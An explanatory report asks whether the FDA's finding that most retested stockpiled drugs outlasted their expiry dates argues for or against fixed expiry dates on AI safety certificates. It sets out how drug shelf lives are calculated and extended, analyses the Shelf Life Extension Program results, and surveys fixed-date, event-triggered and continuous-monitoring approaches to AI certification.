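# Whether the durability of expired drugs counts for or against expiry dates on AI safety certifications

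## Expiry dates on medicines and on AI safety certificates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) retested stockpiled medicines near their expiry dates and found that 88% of the batches were good for at least another year. This result raises the question of whether safety certificates for AI systems should lapse on fixed dates. *Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) reports the figure in a review of twenty years of results from the Shelf Life Extension Program (SLEP). Under that programme, which began in 1986, the FDA tests drugs from federal stockpiles and extends their dates one lot at a time. A lot is a batch that the manufacturer makes together and the laboratory tests as one unit.

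Lawmakers have begun to put expiry dates on AI assessments as well. The European Commission's *Article 44* page lists the EU AI Act's limits as five years for some certificates and four for others. If medicines tend to last long past their expiry dates, the limits on AI certificates might also be too short. Whether that inference holds depends partly on the purpose of each kind of date.

### The date on a medicine

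An expiration date marks the end of the period for which a manufacturer vouches for a drug, provided the drug is stored as the label directs. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the date is meant to ensure that the drug meets standards for identity, strength, quality and purity "at the time of use". The manufacturer runs stability studies and submits them to the FDA with a proposed date and storage conditions. The FDA then checks that the studies support the proposal, as its *Expiration Dates* page explains. The resulting shelf life generally runs from 12 to 60 months in the United States.

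Those limits make up the drug's specification, which can cover impurities, acidity, appearance, how well a tablet dissolves and whether an autoinjector fires. The best known limit is on potency, the amount of active ingredient as a percentage of what the label states. For most drugs the minimum is 90%, according to *The long-term stability of solid-state oral pharmaceuticals*, a study of medicines for long space missions. A tablet at 89% potency therefore fails the regulatory standard, although, according to the same study, a small loss of potency makes no clinical difference for most medicines.

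*The use of expired resuscitation medications for life-threatening first aid conditions* (Charlton, Berry and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on out-of-date emergency drugs, describes the expiry date as the end of the manufacturer's guarantee and notes that a drug does not necessarily become ineffective or harmful afterwards. This fits the FDA's model wording for a warning letter to a company whose product carries no expiration date. The FDA can charge the company with offering "no assurance" that the product meets the standards without alleging that anyone found a bad tablet.

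Strictly speaking, an expired drug is a drug of unknown quality. *Expired Medication*, a paper on the waste of out-of-date medicines, sorts drugs by colour: blue for those within their date, red for those that have expired and degraded, and purple for those that have expired but haven't been tested. Most of the drugs people throw away as red are actually purple. A test would show whether each one has degraded, but households can't run one, and the usual rule treats them all as red.

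The FDA's definition of an expiration date combines a forecast with a prohibition. As quoted in the National Cancer Institute's *Pharmaceutical Product Expiration Date* entry, the definition says the date marks the time during which a batch should remain within its specification, "and after which it may not be used." Later measurements can show that the forecast was too short or too long. If it was too short, somebody has to decide whether to keep the prohibition.

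The forecast is also conditional. It assumes the storage conditions on the label, and the FDA doubts that anyone could work out generally useful extended dates for drugs in people's homes, where heat, humidity and light vary so much. A badly stored drug may be too weak to work or may have broken down into toxic compounds. ICH's *Stability Studies for Drug Substances and Drug Products*, a draft guideline from the council that harmonises drug-testing rules internationally, calls for tests of how long products such as multi-dose vials keep their quality once opened. The manufacturer may have to repeat those tests if it changes the formulation or the container.

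A manufacturer may extend a medicine's expiry date on the basis of further tests, following a plan that the FDA has approved, and the FDA has also approved extensions to relieve shortages. Drugs in the national stockpile can therefore be usable after the date printed on the box. Some packs of the influenza drug Tamiflu still carry their old dates despite an FDA-authorised 20-year extension, and ASPR's *Improving Access to Influenza Countermeasures for U.S. Jurisdictions*, a page from the federal health emergency agency, directs readers to look up the lot number for the date that applies.

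*Shelf Life vs. Retest Date* explains that raw active ingredients, unlike finished medicines, usually have a retest date instead of an expiry date. When that date arrives, the holder has to re-examine the material and can use it in production only if it passes.

### Audits, certificates and approvals

People often use "audit", "certificate" and "approval" loosely of AI systems, but the words name an examination, a finding and a permission.

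In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They propose that independent outsiders do this work. These could be specialist AI assessors, accounting or law firms, security testers or government bodies. The auditor issues a report, which they say should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

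*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria fixed in advance, so an independent evaluation has to come first. Under the EU's AI Act, the certifiers are "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities designate to assess products before they go on sale. Elsewhere a certificate may be voluntary, and then it serves mainly as a signal to buyers.

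A government issues an approval, and the developer may not release the system without it. NTIA treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It considered requiring this for all AI systems impractical, though some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products depend). Others objected that licensing would protect existing companies in the market.

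In this report, an "AI safety certificate" is a formal finding by an auditor, certifier or regulator that an AI system met stated safety requirements when assessed. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) advises readers to "treat certification as perishable", because a safety validation covers one model endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) on one date. On this view, any claim of compliance should name both the endpoint and the date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) likewise calls an audit result a dated claim, and notes that anyone who relies on it later is assuming that the system still has the same name and behaves as it did.

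### When a certificate runs out

A sunset clause is a rule under which a certificate lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. The lapse doesn't change the AI system or its risks, but the holder can no longer cite the certificate as current evidence. How much this hurts the holder depends on the surrounding law. A company whose voluntary certificate lapses loses a selling point, while one whose licence lapses may have to withdraw its product. Renewal usually takes more than filling in a form. According to the European Commission page, extension under the AI Act follows a re-assessment.

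*AI Certification* (2021) suggests sunset provisions for whole certification programmes rather than for single certificates, so that a programme would end unless its managers updated its criteria. These provisions address outdated tests, whereas a sunset clause on a single certificate mostly addresses an outdated result. An unchanged system could still hold a worthless certificate if researchers had since discovered a danger that the original test left out.

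Without an expiry rule, a certificate stays valid until somebody withdraws it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, describes the current default for AI governance documents as "implicit permanent validity" and argues for reversing it. There are three main ways to do so.

The simplest form of expiry is a fixed date. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and Facchini reports that the result serves as regulatory evidence for up to a year. A fixed date is easy to administer, and anybody can check it without knowing anything about the system, but it doesn't take into account what happens between certification and expiry.

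An event trigger requires reassessment after a stated event, such as a model update or a serious incident. Aviation has a well-developed example in DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools used to build aircraft systems. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a change to a tool requires requalification if it affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives, but not if it demonstrably leaves that relationship unchanged. The applicant has to prove which kind of change it is, so doubt counts against the company that made the change.

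Continuous monitoring means ongoing checks of a system in use that replace or supplement periodic assessment. For example, an auditor's software might log a model's behaviour and configuration around the clock and raise an alert when either departs from what the certificate covers. Brundage and colleagues combine this with what they call live certification, in which the certificate lists its assumptions and is suspended pending review once a material change breaks one of them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly proposes treating authorisation as a continuing state. The authority can suspend or revoke it after an incident or a change beyond the approved scope, if it finds that the evidence was faulty, or when regulators revise their thresholds.

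Few proposals rely on a single mechanism. Brundage and colleagues propose choosing the mechanism by how fast each thing changes, with a deep assessment once or twice a year for governance and safety culture, a review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the live service's behaviour. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* proposes that every governance document state which events end its validity, when it must be revalidated even if none of those events occurs, and who is responsible for starting the revalidation.

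Sources disagree, however, about whether re-audits should happen at fixed intervals. Facchini wants them to follow changes to the model instead. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* recommends repeating the test on a schedule, because a provider can replace the model behind an endpoint without notice. A re-audit rule based on model changes is of little use to a customer who never learns of the changes, so Facchini would also require providers to announce them. Someone must then decide which changes require a re-audit, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has no consensus on that yet.

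### Three readings of the drug finding

No one appears to have published an argument for or against drawing conclusions about AI certificates from the FDA's retests of expired drugs. Looser borrowings from pharmacy are common. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reported that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) records that workshop participants repeatedly compared AI with drug development. It finds the comparison useful in arguing for rigorous validation and for surveillance after release, but warns against extending it uncritically. The retest result could support at least three conclusions.

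One interpretation is that fixed expiry dates are overcautious. Most of the drug lots outlasted their dates, so people who obeyed them threw away usable medicine. A company that repeats an AI audit merely because a year has passed may be wasting money in the same way. On this view, certificates should last longer, or until somebody finds a fault.

Another view is that expiry dates are sound as long as a new test can extend them. The FDA tested samples from lots that were nearing their printed dates, gave new dates to the lots that passed, and tested again later. An AI certificate should likewise lapse unless the system passes a new assessment, which would make its expiry date more like the retest date on a raw ingredient.

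On another view, the durability of stockpiled pills is no evidence either way about how long an AI certificate stays accurate, because drugs and AI systems age so differently. A sealed tablet has a fixed composition and decays chemically, whereas developers alter AI systems after release and users put them to new purposes.

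## How a drug's expiry date is calculated

To set a medicine's expiry date, the manufacturer takes measurements for a few years, draws a straight line through them, and extends the line no further than a rule allows. FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) describes the standard method. It is the American edition of *Evaluation for Stability Data* (2003), from the international council ICH. The guidance covers newly developed drugs and isn't binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

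### From measurements to a date

The manufacturer stores samples from at least three lots under the conditions it proposes for the label and tests them at intervals. It keeps other samples in hotter and often more humid conditions to speed up their decay. The shelf life calculated from these few lots has to hold for every future lot the company makes and packages in a similar way.

The calculated shelf life also depends on the starting strength of the lots tested. The FDA wants manufacturers to aim for 100% of the labelled amount when a lot leaves the factory. If the test lots start above that, they can lose more strength before they fail, and the company may set too long a shelf life. A later lot that starts below 100% may then drop out of specification before its expiry date.

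The company then analyses each attribute separately, such as potency, breakdown products and how well a tablet dissolves. The shelf life may not exceed the shortest period predicted for any of them. A tablet that would keep its potency for ten years but stop dissolving properly after three can have a shelf life of at most three years.

The FDA generally accepts that potency, breakdown products and preservatives follow "zero-order kinetics", meaning that their levels change by the same amount each month, however much is left. On a graph this is a straight line. How acidity and dissolution change over time is generally unknown, though a company may fit a line to them where appropriate. Microbiological and qualitative results don't suit this kind of analysis.

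The company then uses regression to find the line closest to the measured points. This line is only an estimate, because laboratory results scatter and the company has few of them, so the company also calculates a 95% confidence limit. For potency, the limit is a second, lower line that shows how low the true average could plausibly be. The shelf life ends when this lower line first meets the specification, which happens before the fitted line does. For breakdown products, which increase, the company uses an upper limit instead. If an attribute might move in either direction, the company uses both limits.

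The textbook formula for the lower limit at time t is:

lower limit = a − bt − k × s × √(1/n + (t − m)²/S)

Here a is the fitted starting potency, b the loss per unit of time, n the number of measurements and s their typical scatter around the line. The average testing time is m, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the testing times and m. The multiplier k comes from statistical tables and is about 1.7 for 21 measurements. The term (t − m)² widens the gap between the two lines as t moves away from m, so the formula deducts much more from a forecast for year eight than from one for year three.

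The FDA's Appendix B has two examples, each with 12 months of data and a proposed shelf life of 24 months. In the first, potency must stay between 95% and 105%, and the lower confidence limit reaches 95% at 30 months. In the second, a breakdown product may not exceed 1.4%, and the upper confidence limit reaches 1.4% at 31 months. Both analyses support the proposed 24 months.

The usual method is less cautious than it could be in one respect, because the confidence limit applies to the average and doesn't guarantee that each tablet or future lot will pass. *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline* (Ermer, 2025), a commentary on the revision of these rules, asks for more discussion of tolerance intervals, which are wider than confidence intervals because they allow for the spread of individual results.

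### Why the weakest lot sets the date

With three lots, the company has three lines and must decide whether it may merge them. It first tests whether the lots decay at the same rate, then whether they started from the same level.

If the rates differ, the company estimates a shelf life for each lot from that lot's own line, and the shortest of the three becomes the product's shelf life. If the rates match but the starting levels differ, the company may use a common rate, but the shortest estimate still sets the shelf life. The company may pool all the data into one line only if the rates and starting levels both match. Pooling usually gives a longer shelf life, because more data bring the confidence limit closer to the line.

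The company uses the shortest shelf life that any tested lot supports because the date will go on lots nobody has made yet. Suppose three lots support 30, 36 and 42 months. If the company used the average, 36 months, any future lot that behaved like the first would fail before its date. The company can't tell in advance which of the three the next lot will resemble, so it has to plan for the worst one it has seen.

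Researchers commonly declare a difference only when there is less than a 5% chance of seeing one so large by accident. The test for merging lots raises that threshold to 25%, so fairly weak signs of a difference are enough to keep the lots apart. The FDA says it uses the higher threshold because most stability studies are small and would otherwise miss real differences. A company can skip the test if every lot supports the proposed date by itself.

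The same principle applies to strengths and package sizes. A drug sold in two strengths and four container sizes has eight combinations. If the company analyses them separately, it can give them different dates or use the shortest of the eight shelf lives for all. If it tests only the largest and smallest containers and the drug keeps less well in one of them, it must assume the drug keeps no better than that in the sizes between.

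### The cap on extrapolation

Companies rarely want to wait out a drug's whole proposed shelf life before selling it, so the FDA lets them extrapolate, which means setting an expiry date beyond the period covered by their long-term data. How far beyond depends largely on whether samples kept in harsher conditions show "significant change", such as a 5% loss of potency from the starting value or a failure to meet the standards for breakdown products or appearance. If a drug meant for room temperature changes significantly in the hottest conditions (the accelerated test), the allowed extension depends on how it performs in milder ones (the intermediate test).

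| Results for a drug kept at room temperature | Limit on the shelf life | Longest date with 24 months of data |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change when accelerated, and hardly any drift or scatter | Twice the data period, at most 12 months beyond it | 36 months |
| No significant change when accelerated, some drift or scatter, with statistical analysis | Twice the data period, at most 12 months beyond it | 36 months |
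| The same, without statistical analysis | One and a half times the data period, at most 6 months beyond it | 30 months |
| Significant change when accelerated but not at intermediate conditions, with statistical analysis | One and a half times the data period, at most 6 months beyond it | 30 months |
| The same, without statistical analysis | 3 months beyond the data period | 27 months |
| Significant change in both | No extrapolation | 24 months or less |

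In all the middle rows, the company also needs supporting data, for example from earlier lots with a closely related formula. For refrigerated drugs, the shelf life can be at most one and a half times the period the data cover, and no more than 6 months longer than that period. For drugs kept in a freezer, it can't be longer than the period the data cover.

Even in the best case, the company may add only a year to the period its data cover. That doubles the shelf life of a new drug with 12 months of data and extends it by a quarter for one with 48 months. In the two cases in Appendix B, the statistics would have allowed 30 and 31 months, but neither company could propose more than 24 because each had only 12 months of data.

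The FDA is cautious because a company can check a straight line against its data only for the period it has tested. A drug might decay steadily for two years and then faster, and the first two years of data might not show that this was coming. An extrapolated date is therefore provisional. The company must keep testing and verify the date when the long-term results arrive, and the FDA asks it to schedule a test for the end of the extrapolated period. This procedure depends on a known pattern of decay, and AI assessment has no established equivalent.

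### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a drug starts at 100% potency, loses an average of 1 percentage point a year and must stay above 90%. The average trend reaches that limit after ten years, or 120 months.

Suppose the company tests three lots at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months, which gives it 21 measurements. They scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the lots are similar enough to pool. The lower confidence limit then falls to 90% at about 95 months, roughly two years earlier than the ten years given by the line itself. If the company had to fit a separate line to each lot, the figure would be about 83 months.

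The cap shortens the date much more than the confidence limit does. With 24 months of data, the date can be at most 36 months, when the average potency would still be 97%. The stability margin, the time between a drug's printed date and the date it would fail its specification, is 84 months on the average trend. About 25 months come from the confidence limit and 59 from the cap. Most of the margin therefore exists because the company had tested the drug for only two years, not because of any decay it saw.

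Changing the rate of loss, with everything else the same, gives very different margins:

| Loss per year (percentage points) | Average trend reaches 90% | Confidence limit reaches 90% | Longest date allowed | Stability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | About 425 months | 36 months | Unlimited |
| 1 | 120 months | About 95 months | 36 months | 84 months |
| 3 | 40 months | About 37 months | 36 months | 4 months |
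| 4 | 30 months | About 28 months | 28 months | 2 months |

The first three drugs would carry the same 36-month date, although one would fail four months after that date and another would never fail. The label alone doesn't distinguish them. The method makes it likely that many drugs will outlast their dates, as many did in the FDA's retests of the stockpile, but it gives no reason to expect this of any particular drug.

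The table is based on the assumption that none of the four drugs changes significantly in the accelerated test, which favors the fast-decaying ones. If the drug that loses 3 points a year failed that test but passed at intermediate conditions, its longest date would be 30 months and its margin would grow to 10.

The first row also illustrates one of Ermer's complaints. Even if a drug loses nothing, its confidence limit falls to 90% after about 35 years, because the limit drifts away from the line even when the line is flat. Ermer argues that extrapolating a confidence limit makes sense only when the drug is really changing. Otherwise the answer depends on how precise the laboratory is and how many samples it tested. The problem is harmless here because the 36-month cap applies long before 35 years.

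### Retest dates and expiration dates

A manufacturer calculates an ingredient's retest date the same way as a finished medicine's expiration date, using the same confidence limit and cap, but the two dates have different consequences.

The FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), the American edition of the ICH draft on stability studies mentioned earlier, allows the holder of an ingredient that passes its retest to use it "immediately" to make medicine. Passing doesn't start a second period of the same length, so a holder who stores the ingredient for another year can't rely on the old result.

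An expiration date doesn't give a pharmacist or patient the option of retesting the drug, and there are practical reasons for this. A drum of ingredient usually sits in a factory with a laboratory nearby, and one sample can represent the whole drum. But finished tablets are spread among many owners, and testing a tablet generally destroys it.

Retest periods normally apply to synthetic ingredients, while most biological ingredients get a shelf life. The FDA's draft extends retest periods to a few well-understood biological ingredients, such as an antibody that shows little or no change while frozen.

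A manufacturer counts the shelf life of a finished synthetic drug from the date of production, when it first combines the active ingredient with the others. If it releases the lot within 30 days, it may be able to count from the release date instead, depending on local rules.

### What a manufacturer gains or loses by a longer date

Nearly all the rules on shelf life limit how long a date may be, and they don't require a company to seek the longest one its drug could support. A stable drug therefore gets a date close to its real lifetime only if its manufacturer finds the extra testing worthwhile.

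The main obstacle to a longer expiry date at launch is the time needed to collect data. A company with 12 months of data can propose a 24-month date, but it would need another year of data to propose 36. Waiting would mean a year without sales, so it makes sense to launch with the shorter date and extend it later. Statistical analysis takes less time than collecting more data. For a room-temperature drug that shows some drift but no significant change in the accelerated test, a proper analysis raises the maximum extrapolation from 6 months to 12.

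Extending the date later takes more work. The FDA's draft calls for acceptable data from at least three lots, and the company needs to have kept samples and planned tests beyond the current date. A longer date also means more routine testing. Each year the company should add at least one new production lot of each strength to its stability programme and test it until the end of its shelf life. At one lot a year, a product with a five-year date has about five lots under test at any time, compared with about two for a product with a two-year date. Each added year also gives a lot another chance to fail. If the company promised to test that lot as a condition of approval, it has to investigate the failure and propose a remedy to the regulator.

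The company benefits from a longer shelf life because wholesalers and pharmacies have more time to sell each package, so less stock goes to waste before anybody buys it. The draft gives only one example of a reason for planning an extension, which is to avert supply problems. After the sale, the company may have the opposite incentive, because it makes another sale when a hospital throws out expired medicine and orders more. The owner of a large stockpile has a much better reason to pay for retesting, since it would otherwise have to buy the replacements.

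The guidelines can't show whether companies keep dates short on purpose, because they contain no figures for the cost of testing or the effect on sales. The cap would produce short dates even if every company wanted long ones. Under the draft, a company that wants to shorten a shelf life after approval must justify it on scientific grounds alone, so a wish to sell replacements wouldn't count.

### The 2026 revision

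The FDA's notice of the draft, published in the Federal Register (2025), invited comments until 25 August 2025. ICH announced on 19 November 2026 that it had adopted the guideline, according to *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The final text followed on 26 November, and RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that it includes several modifications to the draft and that regulators can now implement it. The draft is therefore a good but not certain guide to the new rules on extrapolation.

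For synthetic drugs stored at room temperature or in a refrigerator, the FDA's draft left the existing caps unchanged. It also kept the 95% confidence limit and the rule that the shortest period governs when lots differ too much to combine. The main change was that "greater extrapolation beyond these stated limits may be possible" if the company uses other modelling methods. If the final text keeps this provision, the drug in the worked example might get more than 36 months from its 24 months of data, provided the company could defend its model.

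The draft also relaxed the rules for frozen products. A company could propose extrapolation for a frozen synthetic drug that showed little or no change. For some frozen biological ingredients, it could extrapolate to one and a half times the data period, but no more than 12 months beyond it. The draft's approach to biological products was otherwise cautious, because their attributes may not decline at a steady rate.

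Ermer considered the draft a good balance but thought it contradicted itself on modelling. It allowed longer extrapolation with advanced models in one passage, but stated in another that such models were not meant to replace long-term studies. Ermer also objected to the condition that data show "little or no variability", because the draft didn't define "little" and real measurements always vary. That condition helps determine whether a company can have its extra 12 months without a statistical analysis, so without a clear threshold, companies and regulators could disagree about who qualifies. Whichever model a company uses, the draft would still have it check an extrapolated date against long-term data as they come in.

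## What the FDA found when it retested stockpiled drugs

The way manufacturers calculate expiry dates doesn't show how many drugs outlast them, or for how long. The best evidence comes from SLEP, the FDA's programme for retesting drugs in federal stockpiles. It had been running for twenty years when Lyon and colleagues published its results, after the American Medical Association urged regulators and drug companies to examine the case for longer dates.

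### How the retests work

The programme began as a way to save money. The US armed forces hold large reserves of medicine for wartime, and much of it expires before anyone needs it. In July 1985 the Air Force and the FDA discussed testing the expiring stock instead of replacing it. In the pilot project that followed, the FDA extended the expiry dates of some drugs by up to three years, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Shelf-Life Extension Program* (2021), the manual for the current programme.

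In the years Lyon and colleagues cover, a Defense Department board chose lots that were nearing their expiry dates. The military sent sealed containers from each lot to an FDA laboratory, which ran tests based on those a new lot must pass before it leaves the factory. The tests covered much more than potency; for an autoinjector, which injects a preset dose automatically, they included the preservative and the firing mechanism.

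A lot that failed any test got no extension. If a lot passed every test, an FDA chemist used regression, as manufacturers do, to predict how much longer each attribute would stay within its specification. The lot got a new date only if every prediction was longer than a year. The FDA therefore turned down some lots that were still good but that it expected to fail within the year.

*Shelf Life Extension Program means big savings for U.S. military* (Clarke, 2006), an article in an FDA newsletter, reports that the first extension was usually for one or two years. The FDA tested the lot again a year later and could then add another year, repeating this until the lot failed, reached a limit on extensions or ran out. The FDA therefore only had to predict the next year or two of a lot it had just measured, whereas a manufacturer predicts the life of every future lot from about three early ones.

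### What happened to the 3,005 lots

Lyon and colleagues report on 3,005 lots of 122 products. They count each form of a drug separately, so doxycycline tablets and doxycycline capsules are two products. The FDA refused to extend the expiry dates of 355 lots at the first test and extended those of the other 2,650 (88%), by an average of 66 months.

Of the extended lots, 479 (18%) eventually failed a retest, though 312 of those had already been extended by more than four years. The military withdrew another 1,237 (47%) that had not failed. The remaining 934 (35%) were still in the programme at the time of the count.

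| How the product's lots fared | Products | Lots tested | Lots extended | Extended lots that later failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lot ever failed | 63 | 715 | 715 | 0 |
| All extended at first, some failed later | 20 | 254 | 254 | 41 |
| Most extended at first, no later failures | 13 | 278 | 256 | 0 |
| Most extended at first, some failed later | 16 | 1,675 | 1,402 | 431 |
| At least half refused at first | 10 | 83 | 23 | 7 |
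| Total | 122 | 3,005 | 2,650 | 479 |

All five lots of potassium iodide granules were still good nearly 20 years after their original expiry dates, and none of the 242 lots of ciprofloxacin tablets, an antibiotic, had failed. But the FDA refused 14 of 21 lots of mefloquine, a malaria drug, because the tablets no longer dissolved properly. It dropped all ten products in the bottom group, including mefloquine, from the programme.

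The overall figures depend heavily on which drugs the Pentagon stocked. Three products for use against nerve gas (atropine autoinjectors, pralidoxime autoinjectors and pyridostigmine tablets) make up 42% of the lots. Without the atropine autoinjectors, the share of lots extended would rise from 88% to 93%. Without the pralidoxime autoinjectors, which gained ten years on average, the average extension would fall from 66 months to about 56.

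### Lots of the same drug age differently

Atropine autoinjectors varied more than any other product. The FDA refused to extend 192 of the 687 lots (28%) at the first test. It extended the other 495, of which 302 failed later, some after one year and some after eleven. This product accounts for more than half of the refusals in the study and 63% of the later failures.

Most of the refused atropine lots failed on appearance, 102 because of a brown precipitate and 23 because they were cloudy or discoloured. Most of the rest failed the test for the amount of active ingredient. The military had kept all these lots sealed and under controlled conditions, and Lyon and colleagues don't explain why some lasted so much longer than others.

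Several other products show the same spread on a smaller scale. The FDA refused to extend five of seven lots of procaine penicillin but extended the other two by more than five years. One lot of mefloquine failed 17 months after its original expiry date, and another lasted more than seven years.

The form of the drug matters too. All 12 lots of the antihistamine diphenhydramine in syringes passed, while both lots of the spray failed. The FDA also rejected both lots of inhaled albuterol, an asthma drug, that it tested. Yet Charlton and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which albuterol 20 to 30 years past its date still contained 98% of the stated amount. Both albuterol results come from too few samples to show much about the drug in general.

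This variation makes the 66-month average a bad basis for a new date. If the FDA had skipped the tests and added 66 months to the date on every lot, it would have kept the 355 lots it refused to extend, which had already failed or which it expected to fail within a year. At least 167 of the extended lots would also have failed before the new date, bringing the total to about one lot in six. Although most of the original dates were too short, the evidence on stockpiled drugs therefore favours a fairly short date that a test can extend.

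### More testing finds more failures

A drug's clean record may only mean that the FDA hasn't tested many lots of it. Sulfadiazine silver, a cream for burns, passed every retest for 11 years until the 27th lot failed. The FDA tested diazepam autoinjectors and doxycycline tablets for six years each before it first refused a lot, which was the 48th for diazepam and the 13th for doxycycline.

Lyon and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole programme. Of the 27 products with at least 15 lots tested, 13 had both refusals and later failures, and only five had no failures at all. Of the 63 products with clean records, 48 had fewer than ten lots tested, and 23 of those had only three or four.

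A few passes establish little about a drug's failure rate. If one lot in ten would fail, the chance that every lot tested passes is about 66% with four lots, 35% with ten and 6% with 27. A product that passed four times out of four could therefore easily have a failure rate that would worry a hospital. The paper accordingly treats its groups as a record of past performance, useful for choosing which drugs to test next, and warns that they don't guarantee how future lots will do.

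### Selection, storage and early withdrawal

The 88% figure describes drugs already chosen as good candidates. The FDA didn't test drugs it knew to be unstable, and it left out biological drugs and blood products, according to Clarke. The FDA describes the programme as covering "a limited number of carefully selected drug products". Dropping the ten worst performers also kept their future lots out of the results, which would tend to raise the pass rate over time.

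Under the current Defense Health Agency manual, a lot should also normally be worth at least $10,000 and be within three months of its expiry date. The FDA must have a suitable test for the drug or be able to develop one at the expense of the agency that wants it. These entry rules don't directly favour stable drugs, but they mean the tested lots aren't a random sample of the medicines in a pharmacy.

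*Audit of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Shelf-Life Extension Program*, by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General, gives an idea of how many lots are excluded before testing. It sampled 17 eligible lots from the Strategic National Stockpile, the civilian emergency reserve. The FDA declined to test nine of them and extended all eight that it tested, which is 100% of the tested lots but only 47% of the eligible ones. The sample is tiny, and the nine untested lots shouldn't be counted as failures because the FDA may have declined them for reasons unrelated to their quality.

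The results also may not apply to drugs stored at home. The military kept its drugs in their original sealed containers in warehouses where it monitored conditions, and it refrigerated those that needed it. In *Program Extends Drug Shelf-Life* (Garamone, 2000), a military news report, the Army pharmacist Marc Caouette calls the bathroom medicine cabinet probably the worst place in the world to store drugs. For the same reason, Donna Porter, who co-wrote the FDA study, told Clarke that consumers should keep to the manufacturer's date.

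Early withdrawal distorts the average in the opposite direction. The 66-month average measures how much extra time the FDA had granted so far, but 82% of the extended lots hadn't failed when the FDA last tested them, and many would have lasted longer. Statisticians call such observations "censored". Averaging them gives too low a figure, just as averaging the ages of a group of mostly living people would underestimate human lifespan.

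How much longer depends on why the military withdrew the lots. If it had used them up or no longer needed them, they were probably much like the lots that stayed. If it tended to withdraw lots that seemed close to failing, the remaining lots would make the whole group look more durable than it was. Lyon and colleagues don't report how many lots were withdrawn for each reason.

The average also leaves out the 355 lots that were refused an extension. Counting each as zero lowers the average to about 58 months. That is a reasonable estimate of the time a stockpile manager gained per lot submitted, but still not of how long the drugs last.

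### How the result changed in retelling

Lyon and colleagues conclude that many drugs can outlast their expiry dates, but that the extra time varies greatly. They write that the quality of a drug whose date has been extended "can only be assured by periodic testing and systematic evaluation of each lot". Popular and even scholarly summaries often cite the 88% figure but omit this condition.

Writers often mistakenly report the results for lots as results for products. *Threats posed by stockpiles of expired pharmaceuticals in low- and middle-income countries*, an article about Uganda, reports that at least 88% of "tested products" were extended by a year or more. Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, makes the same mistake, though it warns that the drugs were stored in ideal conditions.

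The share of products that passed depends on what counts as passing. At least one lot passed the first test for 120 of the 122 products (98%). Every lot passed it for 83 products (68%), and 63 (52%) never had a failure. None of these figures is 88%. ProPublica's *The Myth of Drug Expiration Dates*, an investigation of waste in American health care, reports that two-thirds of the drugs were stable every time the FDA tested a lot. That fraction matches the 83 products whose lots all passed the first test, but 20 of those products had lots that failed later.

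*Use of Expired Drugs*, an article on patients' and drug companies' interests, says that no expired drug in the study harmed anyone who used it. But the FDA tested the drugs in laboratories, not on patients. Its results are good evidence of the drugs' quality because they show whether the drugs still met their specifications, but they don't show what happened to people who took them.

### Pills 28 to 40 years past their dates

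Many of the most striking claims about old medicines come from a much smaller study. Lee Cantrell, who helps run California's poison control system, learned of a box of drugs that had sat for decades in the back of a pharmacy. He and his colleagues tested eight of the medicines, all 28 to 40 years past their expiry dates, and published the results in 2012.

Pharmacy Times' *Some Medications Last Long Past Expiration Date* reports that the researchers took three tablets or capsules of each medicine and measured each active ingredient three times. The medicines contained 15 ingredients, but the researchers tested only 14 because they had no reference standard for the other one.

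Joelving reports in *In test, some 50-year-old drugs still potent* (Reuters Health) that 12 of the 14 still met the usual 90% minimum. The two that didn't were aspirin and amphetamine. Pharmacy Times gives 11 because it doesn't count phenacetin, a painkiller that was above 90% in one medicine and below it in another.

Three ingredients measured above 110% of the labeled amount. Drugs don't gain active ingredient with age, so these pills had probably contained too much from the start. The researchers suggested that some might date from before 1963, when the FDA tightened quality control. Nobody could say how strong the pills had been when new, so the researchers could measure how much of each ingredient was left but not how much had decayed.

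The FDA checked more than potency in its own programme. Many of the atropine lots it refused for a brown precipitate or cloudiness might have passed a test of potency alone. Cantrell's team didn't examine safety, and he told Joelving that readers shouldn't conclude that their expired medicines were safe to take. He added that he knew of only one report of an expired drug becoming toxic, which he attributed to an inactive ingredient in one manufacturer's version.

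Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the team nevertheless concluded that its results supported longer dates for many drugs. The study does show that some solid medicines can keep their strength for decades, longer than the FDA programme's longest extension of 278 months. But eight medicines from one pharmacy can't show how common this is, and the team tested no liquids. It also didn't test several lots of the same medicine, so it couldn't detect the kind of variation the FDA found in atropine.

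### What retesting saves

Testing costs far less than replacing a stockpile. According to Garamone, the Defense Department spent $172,000 on tests in the 1997 fiscal year and avoided buying $23 million of drugs, or about $134 for each dollar of testing. The next year it spent $260,000 and avoided buying $40 million of drugs, or about $154 for each dollar.

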